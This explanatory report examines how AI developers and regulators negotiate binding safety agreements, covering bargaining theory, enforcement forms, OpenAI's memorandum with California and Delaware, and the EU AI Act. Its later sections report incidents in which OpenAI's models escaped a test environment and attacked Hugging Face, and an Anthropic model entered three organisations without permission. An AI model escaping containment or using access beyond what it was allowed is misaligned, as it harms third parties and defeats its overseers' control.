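# Negotiation design for binding safety agreements between AI developers and regulators

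## What do AI developers and regulators bargain over?

Governments and the companies that build the most capable AI systems resolve many safety questions by negotiation. Some negotiations produce settlements, such as OpenAI's with two state attorneys general. Others produce voluntary pledges, such as the White House accord of September 2026, which creates no new regulatory requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Negotiations also produce testing agreements, codes of practice, and bills whose sponsors offer relief from old duties in exchange for new ones. Negotiation design is the study of how the setup of such talks changes their outcome.

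A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety standard is a defined obligation on such a company, such as a test before release, an outside audit, or a power to halt a release. An agreement is binding if a court or authority can enforce it against a party that breaks it.

### The parties and what they want

The frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a few others. They earn money by releasing models, so they lose something when a test or an audit delays a release, but they don't necessarily oppose all regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing in four areas (cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers). He also wanted a government agency with the power to block or withdraw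 a model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's draft would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps, the usual measure of computing effort) and that also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

A second essay, on November 30, added a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop a stronger one. Common Dreams, in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, judged the plan more detailed than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. But Amodei is asking for a law that binds every company above the threshold, which doesn't show that Anthropic would accept all the same duties alone. It has taken some steps on its own, such as delaying the training of its next model by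 at least six weeks.

The public side is more divided. Legislatures pass statutes, agencies turn them into detailed rules, state attorneys general bring and settle lawsuits, and the executive sets policy and can make its own agreements. *Self-policing, internal checks*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that on the day of the White House accord President Trump said the US should not "stifle" AI with restrictions and praised the companies for policing themselves. His administration treats AI as a contest with China. Meanwhile, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. When Republicans in Congress proposed in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, a bipartisan group of attorneys general objected, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

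Preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter, is one of the most valuable things Washington can offer a developer. If Congress trades preemption for safety duties, it gives away powers that the states want to keep, so treating "the regulator" as a single party is a simplification. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a draft bill from October 2025, is one version of this trade. It would require frontier developers to disclose how they evaluate and reduce risks, and would bar states from passing several types of AI law for three years. Not every developer wants broad preemption, and Amodei's second essay opposes it, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

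### Why they negotiate at all

Limited information makes it hard for a legislature to write a standard, or for an agency to enforce one, without consulting companies, though in principle they could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models. No standardised external audits exist to provide this information.

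The problem is worst for models that a company uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which a regulator must know how much computing power went into a model and what the model can do to establish that a law covers the developer, but has no authority to demand those facts until it has established that the law applies. New York's law partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. California's SB 53, a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, has no such requirement.

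Even inspectors whom a company lets in cannot always share what they find. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a deep-access investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The published version leaves out some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The investigation also drew on internal models stronger than any available to the public. Costs are probably just as hard for outsiders to judge, since the developer is best placed to know how a six-week delay would affect its business. Economists use the term "private information" for facts that one party knows and the other does not.

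Regulators have the legal power to impose, lighten or withhold burdens. In *Bartering Rationality in Regulation*, Winter observes that agencies frequently use such powers as bargaining chips with business. He adds that only the open discussion of this practice is new.

Rules about AI also become outdated quickly, which gives both sides a reason to keep talking. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, so a rule that lawmakers aimed at a handful of systems could end up covering hundreds. A higher threshold could cover too few. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (reported by the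 Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a limit on how low a model's pretraining loss could go. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan objected that the limit would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of capability, while o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, and scored 149.

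A wrong number does less damage if the parties can revise it, and Anthropic's draft calls for reviewing the criteria at least once a year. But each review also gives a company another chance to argue for a more lenient number.

### Is all regulation a bargain?

In *Regulation Through Agreement*, the legal scholar Sharon Yadin argues that negotiation, often out of public view, is the dominant paradigm of regulation. Yadin concludes that the division between "hard" rules (prohibitions, permits, fines) and "soft" ones (disclosure, voluntary programmes) matters much less than scholars have assumed.

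*Revisiting the Nature of Regulation*, Yadin's 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, traces American car safety law to prior agreements between the federal road safety agency and the manufacturers' associations, although its technical requirements and penalties make it look like plain command. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Meta settled by promising a privacy review of every new product, a data security programme and an independent privacy committee on its board. The case rested on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which in Yadin's view the settlement essentially rewrote. Her AI example is the commitments that the Biden administration negotiated with Google, OpenAI and others.

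Yadin does not claim that every rule is open to negotiation with every company at all times, and she grants that the type of rule matters in some ways, for instance to a regulator's reputation for firmness. Her examples are selected cases, so they show that negotiated regulation occurs in unlikely places but not how much of regulation is negotiated.

The claim that hard and soft rules hardly differ is the weaker half of the argument, and the Meta case arguably counts against it. Meta was dealing with an agency that could sue it under an existing statute, while the companies that made commitments to the Biden administration faced no comparable lawsuit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which found that AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. If the statute explains part of the difference between these cases, then the hard rule did matter, because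 it determined what would happen without a deal. This is an inference from a few cases, but bargaining theory leads to the same conclusion.

### The bargaining model

Economists use several terms to describe such talks. A principal, such as a company's board or a legislature, is the party whose interests are at stake and who appoints a person or body, the delegate, to negotiate for it. The disagreement point is what each party gets if the talks fail, and the surplus is the parties' total gain from agreement over that point. A party's participation constraint is the requirement that it do at least as well by agreeing as by walking away; otherwise it will not sign. A transfer, or side payment, is anything of value that one party gives another to secure agreement. The agenda is the list of matters the parties may settle. A fixed agenda contains only the safety standard, while a flexible one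 lets the parties add transfers or other issues.

*Do Side Payments Help?* (Harstad, 2008) combines most of these elements in one model. Harstad finds that a side payment may be the only way to satisfy one party's participation constraint, but that it also changes whom the principals choose as delegates, and not always for the better. Delegates are hard to avoid in politics because, as Harstad notes in a paper on voting rules, delegates rather than citizens make political decisions.

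The standard account of how two parties divide a surplus comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, had in mind cases such as an employer facing a union or two states trading. He assumed that both bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, and that each knows the other's preferences fully. He measured each side's gain from the disagreement point and then imposed three conditions:

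- The bargainers never settle on an agreement if another one would make both of them better off.
- If they would pick some agreement from a wide set of options, they still pick it when other options disappear.
- If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally.

Nash proved that only the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains satisfies all three conditions. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, later showed that replacing the first condition with a version of the participation constraint leads to the same agreement.

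When the parties can pay each other in money, the rule becomes very simple. Call the surplus S. If one side gains x, the other gains S − x, and the product x(S − x) is largest when x is half of S. So:

*each side's payoff = its disagreement payoff + S/2*

Nash's example shows how money helps bargainers. Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and can only barter. Under the product rule, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 better off and Jack 5. Trading the ball reduces their combined gain, since it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, but Bill has no better way to compensate Jack. If the values were in dollars, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack in cash, and each would gain 9.

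Suppose a safety standard is worth 10 to the public and costs the developer 6. If the talks fail, there is no standard and both sides get zero.

| Outcome | Public | Developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard, no transfer | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Standard, transfer of 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The surplus is 10 − 6 = 4, so the standard is worth having. The developer still refuses it without a transfer, because signing would leave it 6 worse off than walking away. Any transfer to the developer between 6 and 10 would leave neither side worse off than having no agreement. A transfer of 8 splits the surplus equally. The developer receives 8 and bears a cost of 6, and the public pays 8 for a benefit of 10, so each gains 2.

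Money is only a unit of account here, so the developer need not receive a payment of 8. The transfer could be a lighter reporting duty, a faster approval or relief from a state law, and the 8 is the sum the developer would find equally desirable. The 10 is even less certain, because researchers lack good evidence on how to measure the severity of emerging AI risks.

The equal split is more useful as a benchmark than as a forecast. Of its assumptions, full knowledge is the least realistic for AI. Suppose the developer persuades the authority that the standard costs 9. The apparent surplus falls to 1 and the transfer rises to 9.5, so the developer actually gains 3.5 and the public gains 0.5. If the developer claims a cost of 11, the authority sees no surplus, and the two sides fail to agree on a worthwhile standard.

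The example also assumes several things that real negotiators have to arrange. The developer adopts the standard once it receives the transfer, and the authority delivers the transfer as promised, which in practice depends on enforcement. Both sides get zero if they reach no agreement, though a pending lawsuit or a new statute would change that. Value can pass freely between the sides, and they negotiate only over the standard and the transfer. Each negotiator wants exactly what its principal wants. The example also has only one developer, while the White House accord had six.

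## What makes a safety agreement enforceable against each side?

Once a developer has received its transfer, it saves money by neglecting the safety standard, unless someone can force it to comply. Similarly, an authority that has secured the standard may be tempted to back out if it still owes the developer several years of lighter regulation. Whether either side can hold the other to the deal depends mostly on the deal's legal form.

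### The legal forms

| Form | Who can enforce it | Main remedy | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed pledge | Nobody directly | Bad publicity, or a lawsuit for misleading the public | Until the company drops it |
| Memorandum with an attorney general | The attorney general, in court | An order to perform | As agreed |
| Consent decree | The government, before the judge who approved it | Contempt of court | A fixed term, or until the judge ends it |
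| Authority's commitments decision | The authority | Fines, if the law provides for them | As the decision or the law sets |
| Licence condition | The licensing authority | Suspension or loss of the licence | As long as the licence |
| Statute | Whoever the statute names | Penalties and court orders | Until the legislature repeals it |

The White House accord is a pledge, while a memorandum works more like a contract. To enforce it, the attorney general has to go to court, prove a breach and ask for an order.

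A consent decree is a settlement that a judge has approved and issued as a court order. To enforce it, the government only has to show that the company disobeyed it, and the judge can then impose fines. Decrees are not permanent for either side. In Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail (1992), the US Supreme Court allowed judges to loosen a decree after a significant change in the facts or the law.

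Some agencies can issue similar orders themselves. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, settled a privacy case against Facebook in 2012 without a fine, but the settlement made a second offence far more expensive. In 2019, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the 2012 order.

A licence gives the authority an even stronger position, because the company needs permission to operate and the authority can withdraw it. Amodei's proposed agency, with power to block or withdraw a model, would come close to licensing. A statute also covers companies that never agreed to anything. California's SB 53, for instance, lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework.

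### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

The most detailed safety bargain between a frontier developer and a public authority came out of charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit arm, which the nonprofit controlled, and in 2024 it planned to end that control.

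State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI had to deal with Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it operates. Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired an independent financial adviser. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), pressure from the two offices led OpenAI to change its plan so that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

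Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on October 27, 2025, and Jennings issued a matching Statement of No Objection the next day. They obtained about 20 concessions. The memorandum, which the California Department of Justice (2025) published in full, includes these:

- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
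- The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board, but can attend its meetings and receives its safety information. A second director must also serve on the nonprofit board alone within a year.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
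- The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission, a material cut in its own rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- The corporation must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

Some of the terms have little to do with safety. For example, OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists that promise among Bonta's gains.

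In return, the attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring, which was worth a great deal to OpenAI. Under the old structure, an investor's profits above 100 times the original stake would have gone to the nonprofit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that all shareholders now hold ordinary, uncapped equity and the company can go public. The nonprofit received a 26% stake valued at about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* calls the governance terms modest but meaningful, and the loss of the profit caps enormous.

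Whether the public got a good deal depends on what the deal is compared with. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had urged the attorneys general to block the plan, judged the outcome much better than OpenAI's December 2024 proposal, which would have left the nonprofit with no control (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). But the outcome is weaker than OpenAI's previous structure, in which the nonprofit managed the whole business and the mission took priority over profit in every decision.

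### What happens if OpenAI breaks the agreement?

Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. These strong terms make it binding, unlike the White House accord. However, it sets no fine or other penalty for a breach. If OpenAI broke the agreement, a court would probably order it to do what it had promised, and OpenAI would face penalties for contempt only if it disobeyed that order.

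California's promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having given accurate and complete information, and Attorney General Bonta reserved all other rights. He could therefore, in principle, challenge the restructuring itself if OpenAI had misled him. But a court would probably hesitate to undo a transaction in which investors have since invested many billions of dollars, and the threat weakens over time.

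Enforcement also depends on whom the state can sue. The parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit, and the corporation that trains and releases the models is not a separate party. The state can still reach the corporation's conduct through the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain points out that an attorney general can intervene if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duty to the mission, for example by letting a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. Such neglect is harder to prove than a missed deadline.

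The structure has other weaknesses. When the deal closed, the two boards had the same members apart from the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, so most directors were supervising themselves. The corporation's board decides which of its own members count as independent. The committee's exact powers depend partly on a board document from September 2024 that OpenAI has not published. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The coalition doubts that this promise binds the corporation, since it does not appear in the corporation's certificate of incorporation.

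### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed 20 of the commitments. It rated 5 as compliant, 8 as presumed compliant, 1 as partially compliant, 1 as uncertain and 3 as potentially noncompliant. The other 2 were not yet due. The commitments presumed compliant mostly cover things that outsiders cannot observe, such as whether the meetings with the attorneys general take place.

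The best evidence that the agreement has some force is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. He didn't say which models or why, so it's hard to tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous.

The potential failures concern the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the resources that the corporation must give the nonprofit, and the independence of the directors. The coalition's main evidence on the mission rule is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Its staff had linked suspicious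 activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required".

This looks like poor safety management, but it doesn't prove a breach. To prove one, the state would have to show that directors weighed profit in a safety decision, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the board or the committee heard about the early warnings. The attack also happened during testing, and although the memorandum gives the committee oversight of model development as well as release, the only drastic power it spells out is halting a release.

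If a company can choose the text that the state will enforce, it has a reason to choose a weak one. The assessment gives OpenAI as an example. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, alongside its older and stricter Preparedness Framework. The older document provides for outside parties to evaluate models, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The newer one also mostly leaves out models that OpenAI uses internally, which the older one covers. This example comes from OpenAI's critics and concerns one company, but other companies would have the same incentive.

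Soon afterwards, according to the campaign site OpenAI Report Card, OpenAI filled one gap by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit board. The appointment came on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline for a second director who serves only on that board. OpenAI met this duty, which is easy to check because it specifies a date and a number of directors, but nobody can check "consider only the mission" in the same way.

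Neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general seem to have answered the assessment point by point. California responded to the Hugging Face attack by opening a formal investigation, then serving a subpoena, which Bonta announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and then filing a lawsuit on November 16, 2026.

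The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that's true, the right to quarterly meetings has not given the state the information it needs.

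The lawsuit's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on general law rather than on breach of the memorandum, so the case may end without any ruling on what the memorandum requires. The memorandum doesn't protect OpenAI from other lawsuits either. It resolved the office's concerns about one transaction but left both parties' rights in other litigation untouched, and about a year later the same office sued OpenAI over a different matter.

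The general laws also offer remedies that the memorandum lacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting each misled customer as a violation would produce a far larger sum. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its practices is probably the bigger threat.

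OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He added that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations. A settlement could still take the form of a consent decree, which would give California a much better enforcement tool than the one it negotiated in 2025.

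### Binding commitments under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to make a developer's negotiated commitments binding. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider of a general-purpose model to comply with certain duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Its AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk (broadly, one of the most capable models) then offers commitments to reduce such a risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

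These powers have applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The European Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model and impose fines. The Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 101 doesn't list breach of a binding commitment as a separate ground for a fine, although the Commission must take commitments into account when setting fines. The listed grounds are infringing the Act, withholding information or access, and ignoring a measure that the Commission has requested under Article 93. The Commission could argue that a provider infringes the Act by breaching the decision that made its commitment binding. It could also formally request the same measure and fine the provider for refusing, but that would take longer. The EU courts would make the final decision,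 since they can cancel or change any fine.

EU competition law sets clearer terms for binding commitments than Article 93 of the EU AI Act does. Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaking a binding commitment. It can also reopen a case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitment, or if it supplied misleading information. In 2009 Microsoft made a binding commitment to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers. It then failed to show the choice screen to millions of them, and in 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million. Article 93 doesn't list grounds for reopening a case or set a duration for commitments, so a careful negotiator would want the decision itself to specify both.

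In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot can invent facts. DeepSeek offered better warnings, and in January 2026 the authority announced that it had made the offer binding and closed the case without finding an infringement. Under Italian law, it can fine a company up to €10 million for breaking such commitments. The case is a small precedent, and the procedure resembles the one in Article 93. But a clearer warning is easy for a developer to add, so the case doesn't show that a company would offer to delay a model or accept outside control over its tests.

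Enforcement may soon face a harder test. In October 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the Hugging Face attack and three organisations that an Anthropic model had entered without permission. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests as the first test of the rules. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

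KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received their answers on November 24. The Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers have changed their risk assessments since. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported plans for formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

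The procedure can end in binding commitments, but first the AI Office has to open a dialogue, the companies have to make an offer, and the Commission has to find it good enough. To order risk reduction without a company's consent, the Commission needs an evaluation of the model that raises a "serious and substantiated concern". Information requests alone don't meet this requirement. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes the Commission's draft rules for such evaluations, including the use of independent experts.

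The AI Act's exemption for research is the bigger obstacle, since both sets of incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the companies think that argument is weak, they have less reason to offer major concessions.

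### Can a government bind itself?

Developers also need to know whether the authority will keep its promises. In the OpenAI case this was easy to judge, because California's main promise was not to object to one transaction. The state had done most of what it promised as soon as the restructuring closed, while OpenAI's duties continue indefinitely. A promise of lighter rules for the next five or ten years is much harder to trust.

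American law starts from the principle that one legislature cannot bind the next. The reserved-powers doctrine applies this to contracts, so a government cannot sign away its basic power to protect the public. In the classic case, Stone v. Mississippi (1880), the state had sold a company a 25-year charter to run a lottery and then banned lotteries within a few years. The Supreme Court sided with the state, reasoning that the company should have known that the public could change its mind.

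Some contracts still bind a government under the doctrine. In United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey (1977), the Court held two states to a financial promise they made to bondholders, and distinguished promises about money from promises about the power to regulate. A promise never to impose new safety rules on AI models would look much more like Mississippi's lottery charter than a bond.

United States v. Winstar (1996) shows how a government can still make it expensive to change its mind. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators wanted healthy savings banks to take over failing ones but lacked the money to pay them. Instead, they compensated the buyers in kind by letting them count an accounting asset called "supervisory goodwill" toward their legally required capital. One buyer, Glendale, acquired a bank whose liabilities exceeded its assets by $734 million, and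 expected to count the goodwill toward its capital for 40 years.

In 1989, Congress sharply restricted the practice. The three banks in the case then fell short of their capital requirements, and regulators seized two of them. When the banks sued, the government argued that it could not have contracted away Congress's power to change banking law.

The Supreme Court ruled for the banks by seven votes to two, although no opinion on the central reasoning won a majority. Justice Souter's leading opinion treated the contracts as a division of risk. The regulators had, in effect, promised that the government would bear the cost if the law changed, not that Congress would leave the law alone. Congress therefore stayed free to act, and the government owed damages for breach of contract.

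A developer could ask for a similar clause, but Winstar would protect it only if the clause were part of an actual contract, signed by officials with the authority to make one. A policy statement or joint announcement is not enough. Courts also presume that an ordinary statute sets policy and does not create a contract, so a company that relied on preemption would normally have no claim if Congress repealed it. Even a three-year bar on state AI laws, like the one in the Hyperdimensional draft, would outlast the two-year Congress that passed it, so a later Congress could repeal it before it expired.

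Damages are slow as well. Glendale won its case in principle in 1996, but the appeals court did not uphold its final award of about $381 million until 2004. A frontier developer would also have trouble proving its losses, since it would have to show how much more it would have earned under rules that no longer existed. Policy that rests on a president's signature alone can disappear in a day, as when Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025.

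Developers will probably discount such promises, which can prevent a worthwhile deal. In the earlier example, the standard cost the developer 6 and the transfer was worth 8. Suppose the transfer is regulatory relief, and the developer must keep to the standard even if the relief ends. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the next administration will cancel the relief before it is worth anything, the offer is worth only 4, and the developer refuses. The authority would have to promise relief worth 12 to raise the expected value to 6, and it may not have that much to give.

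A right to compensation can rescue the agreement. If the developer expects to recover an amount *d* in damages after a cancellation, then:

*value of the offer = ½ × 8 + ½ × d*

The offer reaches 6 when *d* is 4, so even partial compensation would be enough here. Because legal costs and years of delay reduce *d*, a fixed payment in the contract would be worth more to a developer than a general right to sue.

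The parties can also avoid the problem by staging the exchange, so that each new duty starts only when the matching relief takes effect. Or they can agree that the developer's duties lapse if the government withdraws the relief. A lapse clause protects the developer without a lawsuit, but it leaves the public less protected, because a new administration could end the safety standard by cancelling the relief.

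## What happens to each side if the talks fail?

In the worked example so far, both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. In practice, developers and authorities usually negotiate while something else is pending, such as a bill, a lawsuit or an executive order. A developer that expects a harsh law will accept terms it would otherwise refuse, and an authority that expects no law will accept weaker terms.

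OpenAI's agreement with California is much firmer than the White House accord, possibly because OpenAI had more to lose if the talks failed than the companies that signed the accord did. The attorneys general could have tried to block a restructuring that OpenAI badly wanted.

This comparison should include only the consequences that depend on whether the parties sign. California's SB 53 applies to large developers whether or not they sign the accord, so its burdens gave them no reason to sign.

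### Bargaining under the threat of a law

Economists studying pollution developed the theory of such threats. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator and a firm that bargain over how much pollution the firm will cut. If they fail to agree, the legislature imposes a cut by law with probability *p*, which neither side can change. An agreement can be cheaper than a law because it leaves the firm more freedom to choose its methods.

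The firm compares the cost of the agreement with the expected cost of the law, which is what the law would cost the firm multiplied by *p*, the probability that the law is imposed if the talks fail. The regulator compares the benefits in the same way. Any target between the weakest the regulator would accept and the strictest the firm would accept suits both sides. Segerson and Miceli (1997) proved in their working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists when there is a single firm. A higher *p* generally leads to a stricter target, and bargaining power determines where in the acceptable range the target falls.

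Suppose the safety standard in the earlier example is six weeks of outside testing before a release, and that a test's cost and benefit are proportional to its length. Each week then costs the developer 1 and is worth about 1.67 to the public. If the talks fail, Congress passes a law with probability *p*. The law is clumsier than the agreement, so it is worth only 8 to the public and costs the developer 9.

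Without transfers, the developer accepts at most 9*p* weeks of testing. The authority insists on at least 4.8*p* weeks, because it would do better to wait for the law than to accept less.

| Chance of a law | Fewest weeks the authority accepts | Most weeks the developer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 67% | 3.2 | 6.0 |

If the chance of a law is 50%, a skilled authority could get 4.5 weeks and a skilled developer could hold it to 2.4. If the chance is 10%, nobody could negotiate a full week. The developer agrees to the full six weeks only if 9*p* is at least 6, so *p*, the chance of a law, must be at least two thirds.

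An agreement can therefore protect the public either more or less than a law would. According to Segerson and Miceli's working paper, a high enough probability of legislation makes the ideal level of protection possible but not certain. The paper also found that agreement is less likely when several firms are involved, since each may hope that the others will do enough to prevent the law.

### How a threat replaces a payment

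Now suppose that the full six-week standard is the only one on offer, but that the authority can compensate the developer. If the talks fail, the public can expect 8*p* and the developer −9*p*, which add up to −*p*. The agreement is still worth 10 − 6 = 4 in total, so the surplus is 4 + *p*. Under the equal split, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of that surplus. For the developer, this means:

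*payoff = −9p + (4 + p)/2 = 2 − 8.5p*

The developer also bears the cost of 6, so the payment it receives is 6 more than its payoff:

*transfer = 8 − 8.5p*

| Chance of a law | Smallest transfer the developer accepts | Equal-split transfer | Developer's payoff | Public's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.75 | −2.25 | 6.25 |
| 67% | 0 | 2.33 | −3.67 | 7.67 |
| 100% | −3 | −0.5 | −6.5 | 10.5 |

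Raising the chance of a law from zero to 50% saves the public 4.25. The two payoffs always add up to 4, so once the parties agree, the threat of a law only moves value from the developer to the public. When a law has a 50% chance, the developer ends up worse off than if nobody had proposed one, but it still signs because not signing would be worse. If the chance is above about 94%, the developer pays the authority under the equal split.

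This calculation assumes both sides see the same odds. Suppose the developer puts the chance of a law at 20% while the authority puts it at 80%. The developer then wants at least 4.2 to sign, and the authority will offer no more than 3.6. They fail to agree on a worthwhile standard because each expects to do well without a deal.

### When is a threat believable?

A threat works only if the other side expects someone to carry it out. Segerson (1998), in *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, notes that the regulator must be prepared to impose the mandatory rule if the voluntary approach fails. Under the law in the example, the developer loses 9 and the public gains only 8, so a legislature that weighed both equally would never pass it. The threat is credible only if the legislature or voters care more about the public's safety than about the developer's losses.

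Segerson's paper proposes one way to make a threat more definite. Farmers get a fixed period and a subsidy to meet a water quality target voluntarily, and they may face mandatory controls if they miss it. The model assumes that farmers will keep the improvements they make, such as manure storage facilities. A developer can disband a safety team much more easily than a farmer can undo that kind of improvement, so a similar scheme for AI would need continued checks after the deadline.

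Companies can also lobby against the law. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models a polluter that offers campaign contributions to the legislator who sets a pollution limit, which makes the limit too lenient. In this model, an agreement the regulator can enforce is always better than the weakened law, because the polluter will accept a stricter target to avoid paying for lobbying.

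But most voluntary agreements are not legally binding, so if the polluter breaks one, the regulator can only ask for the law after all. The polluter keeps its promise only if complying costs no more than the law and the lobbying would cost later, discounted for the delay. Otherwise it may sign just to gain time. Glachant finds that an unenforceable agreement can be better or worse than the law, depending on how open the legislature is to lobbying and how heavily the polluter discounts the future.

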